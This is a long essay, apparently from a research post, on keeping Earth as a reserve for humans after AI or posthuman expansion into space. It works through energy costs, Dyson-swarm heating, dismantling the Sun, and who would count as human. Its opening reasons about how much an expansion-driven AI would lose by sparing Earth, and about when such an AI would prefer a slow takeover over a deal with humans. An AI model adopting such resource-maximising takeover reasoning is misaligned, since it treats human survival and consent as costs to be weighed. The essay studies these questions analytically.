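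For an AI that wants the whole accessible universe, even a short delay in expanding would be a far greater loss than leaving Earth its sunlight. Thousands of stars pass out of reach each second, and the sunlight that falls on Earth is less than a billionth of one star's output. A one-second delay would therefore lose the AI over a trillion times as much energy as leaving Earth its light for as long as the Sun shines.

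The length of the delay depends on how fast industry can double. If restraint on Earth halved the size of the first factories in space, those factories would be one doubling behind from then on. If it cut them to a thousandth of the size, they would be about ten doublings behind, which is ten months if they doubled every month or ten years if they doubled every year. Even a ten-year delay would shrink the reachable universe by only one part in 500 million. An AI that has almost nothing but Earth at the start could therefore spare it and lose very little in the long run.

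Ord concludes that there is no great hurry. A year's delay would be worthwhile if it improved the chance of success, or the quality of what people eventually did with each galaxy, by one part in 5 billion. A civilisation that used the time to decide more carefully how to use space could easily gain more than it lost.

The delay would matter more to an impatient AI. If it valued everything 1% less for each year it had to wait, a month's delay would reduce the value of what it hoped for by about 0.08%, some 50 million times the physical loss. Greenblatt points out that such an AI would also have less to gain from a slow takeover and more reason to accept a deal with humans.

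Competition could make sparing Earth an even greater sacrifice. An AI that fell a month behind a rival would have 6% less industry than the rival if both doubled their industry every year, and 50% less if both doubled it every month.

### Alive, comfortable or undisturbed

When people say that sparing humans would take few resources, they may mean keeping humans alive, keeping them comfortable or keeping Earth as it is. The table shows how much power each would take for eight billion people. The figure for comfort is based on 10 kilowatts per person, roughly what an average American uses.

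| What is kept | Power | Share of Earth's sunlight | Share of the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human bodies, at 100 watts each | 800 gigawatts | 0.0005% | 2 × 10^-15 |
| A comfortable life, at 10 kilowatts each | 80 trillion watts | 0.05% | 2 × 10^-13 |
| Earth with all its sunlight | 1.7 × 10^17 watts | 100% | 4.5 × 10^-10 |

The first row leaves out the inefficiency of farming. Crops turn only about 1% of sunlight into food, so feeding everyone with ordinary crops would take at least 80 trillion watts of sunlight. An AI that could make food directly from electricity might need much less.

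The difference in matter is even greater. If each person had 100 tonnes of shelter, soil and equipment, eight billion people would need 800 billion tonnes, which a rocky asteroid about nine kilometres across could supply. Earth's mass is more than seven billion times that amount.

Keeping humans alive would probably delay expansion into space less than preserving Earth's environment would, though nobody has worked out the delays in detail. People could survive in sealed shelters while factories overheated the planet. To keep the oceans and forests as they are, the builders would have to limit their waste heat and pollution on Earth from the beginning, when most of their industry was still there.

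An AI willing to give up a trillionth of the Sun's output could provide humans with about 380 trillion watts. That is 48 kilowatts per person, nearly five times what an average American uses, but it would replace only about 0.2% of the sunlight Earth receives. If the AI later settled other galaxies, giving up a trillionth of its resources would easily be enough to spare the whole planet. But Earth would survive until then only if the AI had planned to spare it from the start, when the planet was most of what it had.

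## Physical threats from stellar engineering and the ageing Sun

Earth could become uninhabitable even if every power in the Solar System kept a promise never to land machines on it or mine it, because its climate depends on the Sun and on whatever surrounds the Sun. Engineering projects could change both without coming near Earth, and the Sun will also change as it ages.

### Light and heat from a swarm

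A planet settles at the temperature at which it gives off as much energy as it absorbs. Schröder and Smith (2008), in *Distant future of the Sun and Earth revisited*, write this balance as

*T* = *T*_Sun × √(*R* / 2*D*) × (1 − *A*)^(1/4)

Here *T*_Sun is the temperature of the Sun's surface, *R* is the Sun's radius, *D* is the planet's distance from the Sun and *A* is the share of sunlight that the planet reflects. The Sun's surface is 5,774 K. Earth is 215 solar radii from the Sun and reflects about 30% of its sunlight, so the formula gives a temperature of 255 K (−18 °C). Greenhouse gases raise the average at the surface to about 288 K (15 °C). If Earth absorbed 1% more energy, the formula would give about 0.6 °C of warming, not counting any changes in clouds, ice or water vapour.

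A complete Dyson swarm inside Earth's orbit would block sunlight from reaching Earth, but the Sun's energy would still arrive as infrared radiation. The machines would have to radiate nearly all the energy they captured into space as heat, whatever they used it for. In *Search for artificial stellar sources of infrared radiation* (1960), Freeman Dyson proposed looking for such structures and pointed out that the hidden star would radiate as much energy as before, but in the infrared.

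At Mercury's distance from the Sun, the swarm would be at about 630 K, too cool to glow visibly. People on Earth would see a dark disc nearly ninety times as wide as the Sun. Earth would receive about as much power as it does now, mostly at wavelengths around 5 micrometres. Plants use light with wavelengths roughly a tenth as long, so photosynthesis would stop.

The builders could leave a gap for Earth's sunlight and lose little energy, but keeping it open would be harder. Every orbit around the Sun crosses the plane of Earth's orbit, so the builders could not simply leave a band of the swarm empty. A collector at Mercury's distance that drifted into the gap would take five or six hours to cross it, and would have to stay edge-on while it did. Every collector's owner would have to follow this rule for as long as the swarm existed. Mirrors outside the swarm could send sunlight to Earth instead,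 but someone would have to keep them pointed at the planet.

A gap would also let Earth overheat. Sunlight would still come through, and the rest of the swarm would send Earth a similar amount of power as infrared. By the balance formula, this would warm the planet by 48 to 63 degrees, depending on how much of the infrared it reflected. If the swarm radiated evenly in all directions and never blocked sunlight from reaching Earth, it could capture only about 1% of the Sun's output before it warmed Earth by one degree. To capture more, the builders would have to direct their waste heat away from the plane of Earth's orbit, or put a filter in front of Earth that let light through and reflected infrared.

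A swarm outside Earth's orbit would leave the Sun visible from Earth, but the inner sides of its collectors would radiate heat towards the planet from every direction. In *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, Peters (2025) calculated the effect of a swarm of solar panels and concluded that life on Earth could continue only if the swarm lay beyond Earth's orbit. A smaller swarm would either run too hot for the panels or take too much of Earth's sunlight. Even the larger swarm would warm Earth enough to require a system to control the planet's temperature. According to Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*, a complete swarm would warm Earth by 140 K.

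The balance formula gives nearly the same number for a swarm just outside Earth's orbit. A complete swarm must radiate all the Sun's energy through its outer surface. Its inner surface is about as hot, so it radiates about as much heat inwards, and Earth absorbs this heat over its whole surface, day and night. The heat on each square metre is inversely proportional to the square of the swarm's radius. The table gives distances in astronomical units (AU), where 1 AU is Earth's present distance from the Sun.

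| Radius of a complete swarm | Warming of Earth, before feedbacks |
|---|---|
| 1.1 AU | 139 K |
| 2.13 AU | 58 K |
| 5.2 AU (Jupiter's distance) | 12 K |
| 9.6 AU (Saturn's distance) | 4 K |
| 30 AU (Neptune's distance) | 0.4 K |

A photovoltaic sphere beyond Earth's orbit would endanger life if it were at 1.1 or 2.13 AU, but not if it were very distant. The report in pv magazine that such a sphere would not endanger life is therefore too broad.

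Peters suggests a partial swarm of solar panels 2.13 AU from the Sun as a compromise. The panels would cover 22% of the sphere at that distance and turn a little under a fifth of the light they catch into electricity, delivering about 4% of the Sun's power. This is 15.6 trillion trillion watts, roughly a trillion times what humanity controls now. Peters estimates that the swarm would warm Earth by less than 3 K.

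That low figure seems to depend on which way the panels lose their heat. If they radiated equally from both sides, the balance formula would give 7 or 8 degrees of warming. Peters couples each panel to a black layer on the outside, which should send more of the heat away from Earth. This design would not work for a complete swarm, because any heat that still entered would have no gaps to escape through and would build up until the inside was as hot as the panels.

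The partial swarm would need 1.3 × 10^23 kilograms of silicon, about 40% of Mercury's mass. A complete swarm of the same panels would have to be about 11 AU from the Sun to keep Earth's warming under 3 K, and would need more silicon than the combined mass of the four rocky planets. Much thinner panels might solve the silicon shortage, but builders in a hurry would have good reason to put their first complete swarm closer in, where it would harm Earth most.

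### Taking Mercury apart

The best-known plan for building a swarm is in Armstrong and Sandberg's *Eternity in six hours* (2013). They wanted to show that a civilisation like ours could send probes to every reachable galaxy using only about six hours of the Sun's output. They would use metal from Mercury to surround the Sun with lightweight mirrors at Mercury's distance, focusing sunlight onto engines. Half the planet's mass, spread over a sphere at that distance, comes to 3.9 kilograms per square metre, or a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick.

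The project starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that

- a third of the sunlight becomes usable energy,
- a tenth of that energy goes into throwing material off the planet, which takes nine million joules per kilogram,
- half the material is fit to become collectors,
- it takes five years to turn the material into collectors and put them in orbit.

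On these figures, the first square kilometre of mirrors could power the lifting of about 34 kilograms a second. In five years that would supply enough metal for nearly 700 square kilometres of mirrors to power the next round of mining. Since each round multiplies the area several hundred times, about six rounds are enough to surround the Sun. In Armstrong and Sandberg's model, Mercury is completely dismantled after 31 years, most of it in the last four.

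They argue that the details hardly matter as long as each generation of collectors can power a larger one. They are right about the mathematics of growth, but the plan also assumes that machines can do every step without people, including cooling a planet's hot core as they mine down to it. In *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, someone who rebuilt the model and tried other strategies, such as using asteroids and building much closer to the Sun, calls dismantling Mercury unlikely. A closer swarm needs less material, since halving its radius cuts its area to a quarter.

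The speed of growth would leave people on Earth little time to object. A swarm growing several hundredfold every five years would go from covering 1% of the Sun to covering all of it in about three and a half years. Humans could easily measure a 1% dimming, but by then they would need a way to stop the builders almost immediately. An agreement would therefore have to settle where the gap goes and where the waste heat is directed before anyone began to build.

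The swarm would also need maintenance to keep its collectors from colliding. Armstrong and Sandberg mention collisions as a drawback but not a major one, because the collectors would have plenty of energy for correcting their courses. If the owners left, died out or stopped maintaining the swarm, fragments from one collision would hit other collectors and produce more fragments. Project Dyson (2026) describes a study by Brian Lacki, who expects such cascades to destroy most unmaintained swarms within a few million years. Arranging the collectors in separate rings would help, but collisions within a ring could still begin after tens of thousands of years.

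A neighbour who abandoned a swarm at Mercury's distance could harm the reserve long after leaving, because sunlight pushes very small fragments outwards and some of the wreckage would cross Earth's orbit. Nobody has calculated how much would reach Earth, but if a millionth of Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm fell on it over a million years, about 165 million tonnes would burn up in the atmosphere each year. That is more than 16,000 times the amount that changed temperatures in the upper atmosphere by 1.5 °C in the government simulation van Berkel cites.

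*Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (Harry, 2026), a survey of engineering projects that might preserve the planet, notes that Mercury's orbit could become unstable. There is a small chance that this would disturb the other inner planets enough for one of them to hit Earth, perhaps 3.3 billion years from now. Dismantling Mercury would remove the danger, but so would steering it now and then by throwing a little of its rock into space.

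### Taking the Sun apart

A Dyson swarm uses the Sun's light, but *On Eating the Sun* predicts that advanced AI will also want the Sun's matter. The post starts from the physicist Seth Lloyd's calculation of how powerful a one-kilogram computer could be. A computer's maximum number of operations per second is proportional to its total energy, nearly all of which is in its mass. A computer that can run its steps backwards need not use up much energy, so in the long run a large stock of mass may be more useful than a steady supply of light, and the Sun has nearly all the mass within four light-years.

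The post concludes that machines will probably convert at least half of the Sun into computers and supporting equipment within 10,000 years. It presents this as a cautious estimate, because technology tends to accumulate and AI would speed up its development. It leaves open whether this outcome would be good.

If matter removed from the Sun left the inner Solar System, Earth's orbit would widen. Schröder and Smith show that when the Sun loses mass slowly, the orbit's size is inversely proportional to the Sun's remaining mass. If the Sun lost half its mass, Earth would be twice as far away and its year would be four times as long. If the removed matter were instead spread evenly inside Earth's orbit, its gravity would help keep Earth where it is, but the matter would no longer shine. In both cases, people on Earth would need an artificial sun.

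Several commenters on the post doubt the timetable. One estimates that pulling the Sun apart against its own gravity would take as much energy as the Sun emits in about 20 million years, though heat already inside the Sun would supply half of that. Finishing in 10,000 years would then take the power of about a thousand Suns. If only 1% of this escaped as waste heat, Earth would receive ten times its present sunlight in addition to any light it already had. The balance formula gives a temperature of around 460 K, which would kill people on Earth during the dismantling, even if a perfect artificial sun were ready to replace the original.

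Another commenter objects that people would never agree to it. Under any system that respected human rights even slightly, many would want to keep living on Earth in their own bodies and having children there. Groups that like having children would tend to grow, so the commenter does not expect them to die out within 10,000 years. The commenter also argues that a majority would not vote to destroy Earth, or even to replace the Sun within a few years.

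The reply is that an imitation Sun could look and feel almost the same from the ground while using less than a billionth of the real Sun's output. One participant asks whether it is worth giving up 80 trillion stars so that the Amish can have the real Sun. The same participant estimates that a two-year delay would put 200 galaxies out of reach, though Ord's figures put the number at about six. The defender of the Sun answers that nobody would have to wait, because builders could start with another star, or take a thousandth of the Sun's mass without affecting anyone on Earth.

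That is a good answer to a builder who only wants to get started, but it does not address one who will eventually want all the matter there is, or one who does not need human consent.

### A brighter Sun

Earth will get hotter even if nobody alters the Sun, because the Sun is slowly brightening. It began with about 70% of its present brightness and now gains 1% every 110 million years, or about 10% over the next billion. In a simple energy-balance calculation, 10% more sunlight would warm Earth by 6°C. The warmer air would also hold more water vapour, a greenhouse gas, causing further warming.

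*Astronomical engineering* (Korycansky, Laughlin and Adams, 2001) uses climate models in which Earth enters a "moist greenhouse" in about 1.1 billion years, when the Sun is 11% brighter. Water vapour then rises high into the atmosphere, where ultraviolet light splits it and the hydrogen escapes into space, so the oceans gradually disappear. In about 3.5 billion years, when the Sun is 40% brighter, a runaway greenhouse effect probably ends all life. Harry also estimates that surface life has about a billion years left. His simulation keeps Earth for 1.7 billion years inside the habitable zone, the range of distances at which a planet can have liquid water. The date therefore depends heavily on where one draws the edge of the zone.

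Plants could die out before the oceans are gone. Rock weathers faster in a warmer climate, and weathering removes carbon dioxide from the air until too little is left for photosynthesis. Estimates of when this would happen range from several hundred million to nearly two billion years from now. Putting carbon dioxide back would feed the plants but make the overheating worse.

These periods are enormous by human standards but short compared with the trillion years for which Finnveden and colleagues think an institution might keep the same goals. If a guardian lasted that long and only kept intruders away, Earth would be lifeless for about 99.9% of the time it was protected.

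### The red giant

In about five billion years the Sun will run out of hydrogen in its core and begin to swell. Schröder and Smith calculate that it will reach its greatest size 7.59 billion years from now. It will then be 256 times as wide and 2,730 times as bright as today, with a radius of 1.2 AU.

By then the Sun will have lost a third of its mass as gas, which alone would widen Earth's orbit to 1.5 AU, safely outside the star. But Earth's gravity will also raise a bulge on the Sun's surface. Because the giant Sun will take thousands of years to rotate once, far longer than Earth takes to orbit it, the bulge will lag behind Earth and pull it back, making it spiral inwards. Schröder and Smith conclude that the Sun will swallow Earth. To escape, a planet would need to orbit at 1.15 AU or more today.

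Later studies disagree about whether Earth will survive the Sun's expansion. *Population synthesis of exoplanets accounting for orbital variations due to stellar evolution* (2023) predicts that Earth will survive, orbiting at 1.92 AU. Its calculation leaves out the pull of the tidal bulge that Earth would raise on the Sun, but the paper argues that including it would not change the outcome. The review *The evolution and delivery of rocky extra-solar materials to white dwarfs* (2024) says that the Sun will probably engulf Earth, but adds that the theory of these tides is poorly constrained.

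The newest calculation is more favourable to Earth. In *The fate of Earth during the Sun's giant phases*, Esseldeurs, Mathis and Decin (2026) calculated the tides from the internal structure of giant stars and found them weaker than earlier formulas gave. In their main model, Mercury and Venus are lost, but Earth survives both giant phases. With an older tidal formula, the Sun engulfs Earth in the second phase.

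The result also depends on how fast the Sun sheds gas in that phase, because Earth drifts further out if the Sun loses more mass. Esseldeurs and colleagues use the star L2 Puppis as a guide because it began with nearly the same mass as the Sun, but two measurements of its gas loss differ by a factor of about 80. They think Earth will probably survive, but admit that observations of some double stars suggest stronger tides than their theory predicts.

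At 1.5 AU from a star 2,730 times as bright as today's Sun, the balance formula gives a temperature of about 1,500 K, which is hot enough to melt basalt. Earth might narrowly survive as a ball of rock, but the people in a reserve would have to move or shade the planet long before then to survive.

### Keeping an old Earth habitable

The simplest remedy for a brighter Sun is a sunshade, best placed near a point 1.5 million kilometres from Earth, towards the Sun, where the gravity of the two bodies would keep it in step with the planet. To block 10% of Earth's sunlight, and so cancel the next billion years of brightening, the shade would have to be about as big as Russia. Anyone who could build a swarm could easily build one. The point is slightly unstable, so the shade would need constant steering, and whoever steered it could also use it to harm people on Earth.

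The shade would have to grow as the Sun expanded. Harry describes one for the red-giant stage that would hide the Sun completely. It would be 700,000 kilometres across and hang on a tether from a counterweight further out, so that the Sun's pull on the counterweight balanced the pressure of sunlight and gas on the shade. The tether would contain 6 × 10^15 tonnes of carbon in a form that nobody can yet make in bulk. If the shade failed, everything on Earth's surface would die within hours, so Harry proposes keeping folded replacements ready on the Moon.

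With the Sun hidden, Earth would need another source of light. Harry would fuse hydrogen and helium in reactors floating in Jupiter's atmosphere and send the energy to Earth as laser light through several relays. A reflector about 10 kilometres wide would circle Earth once every 24 hours to imitate sunrise and sunset.

Korycansky and colleagues would move Earth instead, using an asteroid or comet with a mass of 10^19 kilograms, roughly 200 kilometres across. The object would pass just in front of Earth, and its gravity would pull the planet forwards, transferring a little energy to it. The object would regain that energy by flying past Jupiter on the way out, then travel far beyond the planets and return about 6,000 years later for another pass.

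Each pass would widen Earth's orbit by an average of 75 kilometres. After about a million passes over 6.3 billion years, Earth would be at 1.5 AU. The Sun would then be 2.2 times as bright as now, and Earth would receive about the same sunlight as it does today. The total energy needed is less than the Sun emits in a month, and Jupiter's motion would supply nearly all of it.

The object would also need small course corrections of around 60 metres per second at the far end of each orbit. An extra pass by Saturn could reduce these almost to zero, but only if the object's distance from Saturn were accurate to within about 10 centimetres. With an error of 100 metres, the corrections would still be only a few metres per second.

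A much bigger mistake would be fatal, because the object would pass Earth at a height of only 3,600 kilometres. Harry says an impact would destroy life at least down to the level of bacteria. If the chance of hitting Earth were one in a million on each pass, the chance of at least one impact in a million passes would be 63%. To keep the total risk below 1%, the operators would need to keep failures below one in 100 million passes for billions of years. Even successful passes would raise tides around ten times as strong as the Moon's and might disturb the Moon's orbit. Earth's final orbit would be so close to Mars's that Mars would also have to be moved.

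Harry prefers a stream of oxygen from Jupiter, aimed to fly past Earth at 120,000 tonnes a second for 100 million years. The stream would move Earth only to 1.2 AU, which is far enough to escape the Sun as a red giant by Schröder and Smith's estimate. It would do little harm if it went off course. Harry simulated the new orbit for 100 million years and found it stable, though Earth would have to stay there for billions of years. *The Cosmic Hitchhikers Hypothesis* (2022) mentions another idea, from McInnes, which is to move the planet slowly using sunlight pushing on a giant reflective sail.

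The last remedy is to make the Sun lighter, because lighter stars burn their fuel more slowly. In Harry's version, a swarm of mirrors would concentrate about 1% of the Sun's output on a small patch of its surface, heating the gas until it flew off. Building the swarm would use only 0.7% of Mercury's mass. It would remove 5 × 10^19 kilograms a year, or 13% of the Sun's mass over about five billion years. In Harry's simulation, Earth stays in the habitable zone for 9.2 billion years instead of 1.7 billion. Sending energy back into the Sun could also dim it directly, because a star expands and cools when energy is added to it, according to Centauri Dreams' *Dyson sphere feedback a clue to new observables* (2022).

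A lighter Sun could suit both sides of the dispute over *On Eating the Sun*, because the machines would get matter and Earth would get a longer-lived star. One commenter proposes removing two-thirds of the Sun's mass, leaving a dim red star that could burn for trillions of years, and using mirrors to bring Earth enough light. But even if the machines agreed to leave Earth a smaller Sun, they might be unwilling to remove the mass as slowly as Harry would. To take half the Sun's mass in 10,000 years, they would have to remove it about two million times as fast as that.

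Harry lists other jobs for the caretakers of an old Earth. The continents will stop moving in about 1.45 billion years as the planet's interior cools, which would end the recycling of elements that living things need. He would replace the lost heat by sinking 8.2 tonnes of antimatter a year into the planet in containers. A shielding swarm might protect Earth from a nearby exploding star or a gamma-ray burst like the one in Egan's *Diaspora*, if someone foresaw the event.

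Several of these schemes are very speculative, but a sunshade needs no new physics and would be enough for the first billion years or more. A promise to leave Earth alone would not provide a sunshade, and it would still allow neighbours to darken the planet, overheat it or shower it with debris from a distance. From the beginning, humans would need limits on what others did around the Sun. Later, they would also need someone to look after the planet, either a guardian AI or their own descendants.

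The caretakers would also need materials that their neighbours might already have used. Harry calculates that the fusion fuel in the giant planets could light Earth for nine quadrillion years. Digital minds that burned it fast enough to match the Sun's present output would use it up in about four million years. An agreement to reserve Earth would also have to reserve some of that fuel, long before anyone there needed it.

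## What humans would get, and who would count as human

Even if Earth stayed safe and habitable, the people there could be poor, sick or powerless. Most proposals for a reserve are clear about the territory but vague about what else its inhabitants would need. A blank cell in the table means the proposal contains no definite promise on that point.

| Proposal | Land | Income | Medicine and long life | Self-government | Share of space |
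|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bernal | Earth | | | | |
| Moravec | Earth | Payments from taxes on robot companies | Treatment for almost anything, with lifespans in a broadly human range | Only humans vote | A homestead, for those who leave for good |
| Yudkowsky, 2001 | Earth, if enough people stay | | | Freedom within the Sysop's rules | An equal share of the Solar System for each person who uploads |
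| Bostrom, 2014 | The Milky Way | | | | The same galaxy |
| Tegmark's libertarian utopia | Human-only zones on Earth | Whatever their property earns | | | |
| Shulman and Bostrom | | 0.01% of all resources | | | Possibly, as part of the 0.01% |
| *Sanctuary for Humans* | Earth or the Solar System | | | | The rest of the Solar System, in the larger version |

Only Moravec covers all five. People on his Earth would also have medicine for "every physical, mental or cosmetic whim" and the chance of luxury trips around the Solar System. Their incomes would vary, because he expects small "tribes", rather than large countries, to share out the taxes on robot companies.

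*Sanctuary for Humans* would give humans only land. It would shelter everyone now alive "indefinitely", but would not provide medicine to extend their lives. The longest documented human life lasted 122 years, so if people keep ageing as they do now, the last person with a claim will die in little more than a century.

A share of space could give humans the income they would otherwise lack. One commenter on the post suggests that people with no use for their share of the universe's computing power could rent it out until they needed it. The rent might rise with the digital economy, but people who held only Earth would have no share of space to rent out.

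### How many people would fit

Earth receives about 1.73 × 10^17 watts of sunlight, or 22 megawatts for each of eight billion people. If each person used 10 kilowatts, as Americans do, that sunlight could in principle support 2,160 times as many people. A population growing by 1% a year would reach that number in about 770 years. There would then be 17 trillion people, with less than nine square metres of land each and no sunlight left for forests or crops.

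Heat would become a problem much earlier. Nearly all the power people use ends up as heat. Solar panels on the ground add little, since most of the sunlight they catch would have warmed Earth anyway. Fusion plants and orbiting collectors that beam power down would add a lot. If 120 billion people used 10 kilowatts each from such sources, they would add 1% to the energy Earth absorbs, enough to warm it by about 0.6 °C.

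| Limit | People at 10 kilowatts each | Years to reach it at 1% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 °C of warming from fusion or beamed power | 120 billion | 270 |
| All the sunlight that reaches Earth | 17 trillion | 770 |
| The Sun's whole output | 4 × 10^22 | 2,900 |
| All the starlight of the Milky Way | 4 × 10^33 | 5,500 |

Making the reserve bigger would delay the point at which it fills up by surprisingly little. Bostrom's galaxy-sized reserve would be full after 5,500 years if people could spread through it fast enough, but even light takes about 100,000 years to cross it.

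Today's human population could live very well. In the interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, Shulman estimates that capturing 5 or 10% of Earth's sunlight would give each person about a million watts. If machines became as efficient as living things, that could run 50,000 AI workers with brains like ours, or 10,000 human-sized robots, for every person alive. If the population grew a hundredfold, each person would have 10 kilowatts. At 1% annual growth, that would take about 460 years.

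The world's population is now growing by slightly less than 1% a year, and the United Nations' 2024 projections have it peaking in the 2080s, so 1% is not a forecast. But much longer lives would mean faster growth or fewer births. About 130 million babies are born each year, so if nobody died and births stayed the same, the population would grow by 1.6% a year at first. If people lived for a thousand years on average, a population of eight billion would stay steady only if it had eight million births a year, or two children per couple every thousand years.

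Anyone who promises both long life and a fixed territory has to limit births, persuade people to leave or let each person's share shrink. At 1% growth, emigration would have to start at 80 million people a year, and the emigrants would need somewhere to live. Without emigration, each person's share would halve every 70 years. People in a reserve might have to accept the kind of birth limits that Shulman and Bostrom suggest for digital minds.

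Heat would also limit self-government on a reserved Earth. Shulman argues in the interview that strict building rules in one country would push industry to others, and gives the example of the United Arab Emirates increasing its income a hundredfold while the United States holds back. A community that took in such industry could warm everyone else's land. Communities could run their own schools and courts, but they would need a common limit on energy from outside.

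### Tests of membership

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), the inventor Ray Kurzweil coined the term "Mostly Original Substrate Humans", or MOSHs, for people who still think with their own neurons and have no neural implants. His timeline *Merging Human and Machine* (Kurzweil 2000) ends with MOSHs in a small minority. By then, most people with biological brains have implants, software minds modelled on humans also claim to be human, and there is no clear line between humans and computers.

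In *Humanity's End* (2010), the philosopher Nicholas Agar instead draws the line at enhancement that would make people more capable than the most capable unenhanced human. He accepts moderate enhancement, which stays within that limit. According to Jamie Bronstein's *Book review* (2010), Agar defines a species as a group whose members normally can and want to have children with one another.

These ideas suggest three tests, which disagree about some fairly ordinary cases.

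| Person | Could have children with other humans | Has original neurons and no implants | Is within the natural human range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A child whose genes doctors edited to prevent a disease | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A child with edited genes who is cleverer than any natural-born human | Yes | Yes | No |
| A paralysed woman with a brain implant that lets her use a computer | Yes | No | Yes |
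| A man with an implant that lets him remember everything he reads | Yes | No | No |
| A child whose mother uploaded herself after the birth | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An upload who thinks exactly as well as she did before | No | No | Yes |

The first test would let in the man with the perfect memory, and anyone else who made their brain superhuman but kept a fertile body. The test also depends on what people want. If unenhanced people stopped wanting to marry people with edited genes, Agar's definition could start to exclude the edited people even though they hadn't changed. Bronstein also points out that reproduction in a laboratory could produce all kinds of mixtures, and she suggests defining a species by "a common act of social reproduction" instead. That term covers much more than childbirth, so an upload who helped to raise her grandchildren might belong.

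The neuron test excludes the paralysed woman, which seems cruel and pointless. It would also be hard to apply in Moravec's hospitals, where robot physicians could rebuild a dead patient from a digital recording, because the patient would have a living brain again after existing for a time as data.

The human range also depends on which people are counted. If it includes everyone alive, each generation of improved children raises the limit for the next. Agar avoids this by measuring against natural-born humans, but his limit would rule out very long lives. A commenter on *Sanctuary for Humans* thinks a physical brain may eventually have trouble holding a thousand years of memories. Anyone who lived that long might have to choose between forgetting and exceeding the limit.

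It would probably be better to separate the right to live on Earth from the rules on what people there may become. The danger that worries Moravec is a reason to restrict certain abilities, whoever has them, and that doesn't require defining humanity. The paralysed woman could keep her implant, and the man with the perfect memory could keep his unless it made him a threat. Birth or family ties could determine who has the right to live on Earth, which would cover the child of the uploaded mother.

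Someone would still have to judge the hard cases, and nearly everyone would have a stake in the answer. If residents divide a fixed income, each receives more when fewer people qualify. Outsiders who want the land also gain from a strict test, because it leaves fewer people in the reserve. But if humans own a fixed share of all resources, such as the 0.01% that Shulman and Bostrom consider, digital minds gain from a loose test. If uploads counted as human and copied themselves until they outnumbered biological people a thousand to one, an equal division would leave biological people about a thousandth of the human share. A partial safeguard would be a rule that anyone already living in the reserve keeps their home if the test later changes.

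### Reasons to stay human

Agar mainly argues that the value of many experiences depends on the species having them, so humans have a strong reason to remain human. According to Bronstein, Agar fears that radically enhanced people would not share our relationships, our culture or even our morality. Bostrom expects posthumans to enjoy chess and quantum physics, but Agar sees no good evidence for this. Bronstein agrees with Agar, noting that humans are related to chimpanzees but few take much joy in picking lice out of each other's hair.

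A critic could answer that the enhanced person wouldn't miss what she had stopped valuing, but people don't usually accept this reasoning elsewhere. Someone who loves his children would refuse a drug that made him indifferent to them, even if he knew he would be content afterwards. Agar's argument does lack a way to tell how much change is too much, and some people may care about few of the things that would be lost.

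Agar also doubts that posthumans and unenhanced humans could live together. The gap in ability might be like the one between humans and chimpanzees, and people with thousands of years left to live would have good reason to test new medicines on people with only decades left. A reserve would put some distance between the two groups, but Agar's fears are also a reason to distrust any promise by posthumans to preserve it.

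### Leaving, and growing up inside

The reserve could gradually empty if people are allowed to leave to become more than biological humans. Forbidding them to leave would confine them, including children who never agreed to live there.

Earth could keep its biological human population even if people were free to leave. A community will not shrink if the number of children per couple, multiplied by the fraction who stay, is at least two. If 15% of each generation leaves, 2.4 children per couple are enough, and if half leave, four are needed. The Amish of North America let people decide as adults whether to join the church, and roughly 85% do. Because they also have large families, their numbers double about every twenty years.

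Departures could solve the problem of population growth. With 28 years between generations, 1% annual growth means about 2.6 children per couple, so the population would hold steady if about a quarter of each generation left. But the number who wanted to leave is unlikely to match the number who had to. Young Amish people who leave their community also gain much less than an immortal life with a far better mind. If nine in ten people wanted that life, each couple who stayed would need twenty children to keep the population steady.

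If enough people left Earth, the few who stayed would hold a whole planet. Yudkowsky would give them Earth only if their population were above some minimum. But Earth would still be their only home if their population fell below that, so a minimum population seems a bad condition to attach to the promise.

The severance payment in Moravec's exit clause matters because, without it, a reserve could fill with people who had never been able to afford anything else. It would be wrong to treat their presence as a choice. Bronstein warns that the world's poor, who cannot always get treatment for malaria, would have no access to enhancement.

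Children are the hardest case. Doctors can make some genetic changes only before birth, so a child whose parents refuse them can't get them later, even with a right to leave at eighteen. A child whose parents accept large changes may be too enhanced to stay. A reserve could at least give every young adult honest information about life outside, the money to leave and a trial period with reversible changes. But information may not be enough. In the last stage of Kurzweil's timeline, people without implants can't take a meaningful part in conversations with people who have them, so someone brought up in the reserve might have to decide whether to leave without anyone being able to explain life outside.

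### Machines and animals on a human planet

*Sanctuary for Humans* proposes a territory strictly for humans, which would exclude digital minds even as doctors. In Moravec's proposal, Earth is full of robots because people need them as sentries, detectives, bodyguards and physicians. Without robots, people would have to do this work themselves, and they would do it less well.

A reserve that excluded all digital minds could still import the results of their work. Shulman's interview describes AI scientists on orbiting computers who send new drug designs down to Earth. Human doctors could then use superhuman medicine, although a surgeon who needed help within a fraction of a second would want the computer fairly close. Uploaded parents could call or visit their children. If digital minds did live on Earth and could feel, human residents would have to decide whether to treat them as neighbours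 or servants, and Moravec's plan to deny them the vote would look much worse.

Animals rarely come up in these proposals. Bostrom includes them in his galaxy, and Shulman and Bostrom want institutions that protect the interests of animals as well as humans. An Earth with 17 trillion people would have hardly any wild animals, so a limit on the human population would matter more to animals than most other terms.

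Keeping nature as it is may also be the wrong aim. In a footnote to his book *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom imagines an advanced civilisation that finds Earth and wants to preserve its human predators, including death squads, as part of the planet's natural diversity. He thinks this would be appallingly callous, and uses the example to criticise people who want to preserve predators in the wild for the same reason. Some readers object that the visitors have no right to preserve what they don't own. That objection matters for a reserve, because people who own Earth can decide for themselves whether to cure a disease or leave a forest alone, while people kept in a reserve by someone else can only hope that their keepers make the same choice.

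### Influence and purpose

If humans kept a comfortable Earth but got no share of space, they would have little say over nearly everything that happened afterwards. They might negotiate a vote in some larger assembly, but a vote is worth less to people who cannot follow the debate. The sociologist James Hughes hopes for a democracy in which humans, posthumans and chimpanzees have common rights. Bronstein reports Agar's reply that it is unclear how anyone would come to accept this, and adds that chimpanzees have no part in politics today.

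In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom mostly asks what people would live for once machines could do everything better, so that no goal depended on human effort. He points out that idleness is not always a failure, since most people are glad that children no longer work in factories and that old people can retire. He thinks much of what people would still find worth doing could come from their dealings with one another.

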